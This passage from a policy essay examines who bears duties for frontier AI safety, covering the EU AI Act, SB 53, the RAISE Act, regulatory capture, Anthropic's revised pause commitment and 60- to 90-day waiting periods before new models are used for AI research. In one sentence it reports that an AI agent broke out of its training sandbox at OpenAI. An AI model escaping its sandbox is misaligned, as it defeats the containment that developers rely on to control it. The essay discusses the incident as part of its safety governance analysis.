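| Instrument | Who has the duty | Main task | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Contribution to risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Contribution to risk, limited by capacity |
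| New York's RAISE Act | Developers that meet similar tests | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Contribution to risk, limited by capacity |
| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and several philanthropists | Pay for safety research | None stated, as the donors volunteered |
| Employees' letter | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | Capacity |
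| Anthropic chief executive's proposal | Frontier developers, and an agency to oversee them | Accept testing, wait before using new models for AI research | Contribution to risk for developers, capacity for the agency |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Every frontier developer | Show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Contribution to risk |

None of them uses benefit as its main ground, although it would be the easiest way to raise money.

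### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Critics suspect it when the head of a leading AI company proposes AI laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position might gain if everyone had to slow down, or if its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with new rules. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the later proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

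In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. The details of the second essay are a better answer to that charge. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants a federal law to be a floor that states can build on. A company seeking protection from regulators would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and to shield from lawsuits companies that follow the federal rules. A capability threshold also restrains the leading company first, because its models reach the threshold before anyone else's.

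This leaves open who would write the thresholds. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies, so an agency would depend on their advice, as the EU's expert group relied on industry members. Karpf's question would matter even if every chief executive were sincere. A reasonable compromise would let companies explain what is technically possible, while people with no stake in the result decide how much risk is acceptable.

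### Anthropic's promise to pause

Young thought that people can discharge a shared responsibility only by acting together. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 to justify dropping its 2023 commitment to unilaterally pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

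Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without the fixed trigger, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that made the company stop. The change also made it harder to hold Anthropic to account. Someone who had promised to stop at a certain point, and did not, would be in the position of landowner E, who owed a definite sum by a definite date. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise that depends on its own view of the race and the risk.

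Companies' actions later that year suggest that they can do more alone than this argument implies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it did something similar in September. After an AI agent broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment for training, the company paused work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Fixing security holes during such a pause makes a company's models harder to steal, whatever its rivals do.

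But companies acting alone do seem to stop early. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it, though Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributed this to pressure from investors and a high-stakes race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September plan to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

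Acting together might not achieve much either if the shared rule is weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modeled how the waiting periods would affect when AI reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, while Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative model, but this reason is plausible and would apply even if every company obeyed.

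So each company can meet some of these duties alone, by testing its models, securing them and delaying a particular step, although none can slow the whole frontier by itself. Anthropic could also have replaced its old promise with a conditional one, to pause if developers with comparable models did the same. Such a promise needs a way to check what the others are doing, because otherwise every company could truthfully say that it was waiting for the rest. That is a good reason to build the tools that the employees' letter asks for, but it doesn't justify doing nothing until they exist.

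### Suppliers, investors and public buyers

The laws and proposals focus on developers. Companies that only make chips or rent out computing power have no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53, although they can see who is preparing a very large training run. Amodei's change of mind about computing power gives them an even smaller role. Parekh, writing partly for investors, notes that a limit on computing power would have directly reduced demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds do not. Amodei supports three bills that could affect suppliers, including one on chip security, but mainly to restrain China.

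Investors have no duties either. They gain from faster development and can influence it, and their money can pay for an expensive training run long before a developer's revenue reaches the states' threshold. On the benefit ground, they would be obvious candidates to fund shared safety research. They could also ask for an outside evaluation before they invest. Slower development need not ruin them. Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait, though one morning's trading is very weak evidence.

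These instruments treat governments as regulators, but governments also buy and use AI. According to the OpenAI post, countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. The EU Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so some of the most consequential buyers face the least scrutiny. A government could put safety conditions in its contracts, as Milwaukee's council did when it bought staff clothing. But a government that depends on a company for its defence may find it harder to block that company's next model, which weakens the case for trusting that government as an independent tester.

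### Evidence of compliance

Most of these duties are too new for anyone to know how well companies meet them. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. Starting in January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary, with names removed, of the incidents that developers report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California carries out its law will affect how others govern AI in the United States and abroad.

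For now, much of the evidence comes from the companies. The account of OpenAI's September pause comes from OpenAI itself. Anthropic's count of 18,000 repairs, like the Bangladesh Accord's repair rates, does not show how many problems remain. Outsiders have begun to do some of the checking. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work there. A White House accord signed by the heads of AI companies recommends similar steps for the whole industry. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This is a good reason for a waiting period, but checking whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days would require records of who used each new model and for what.
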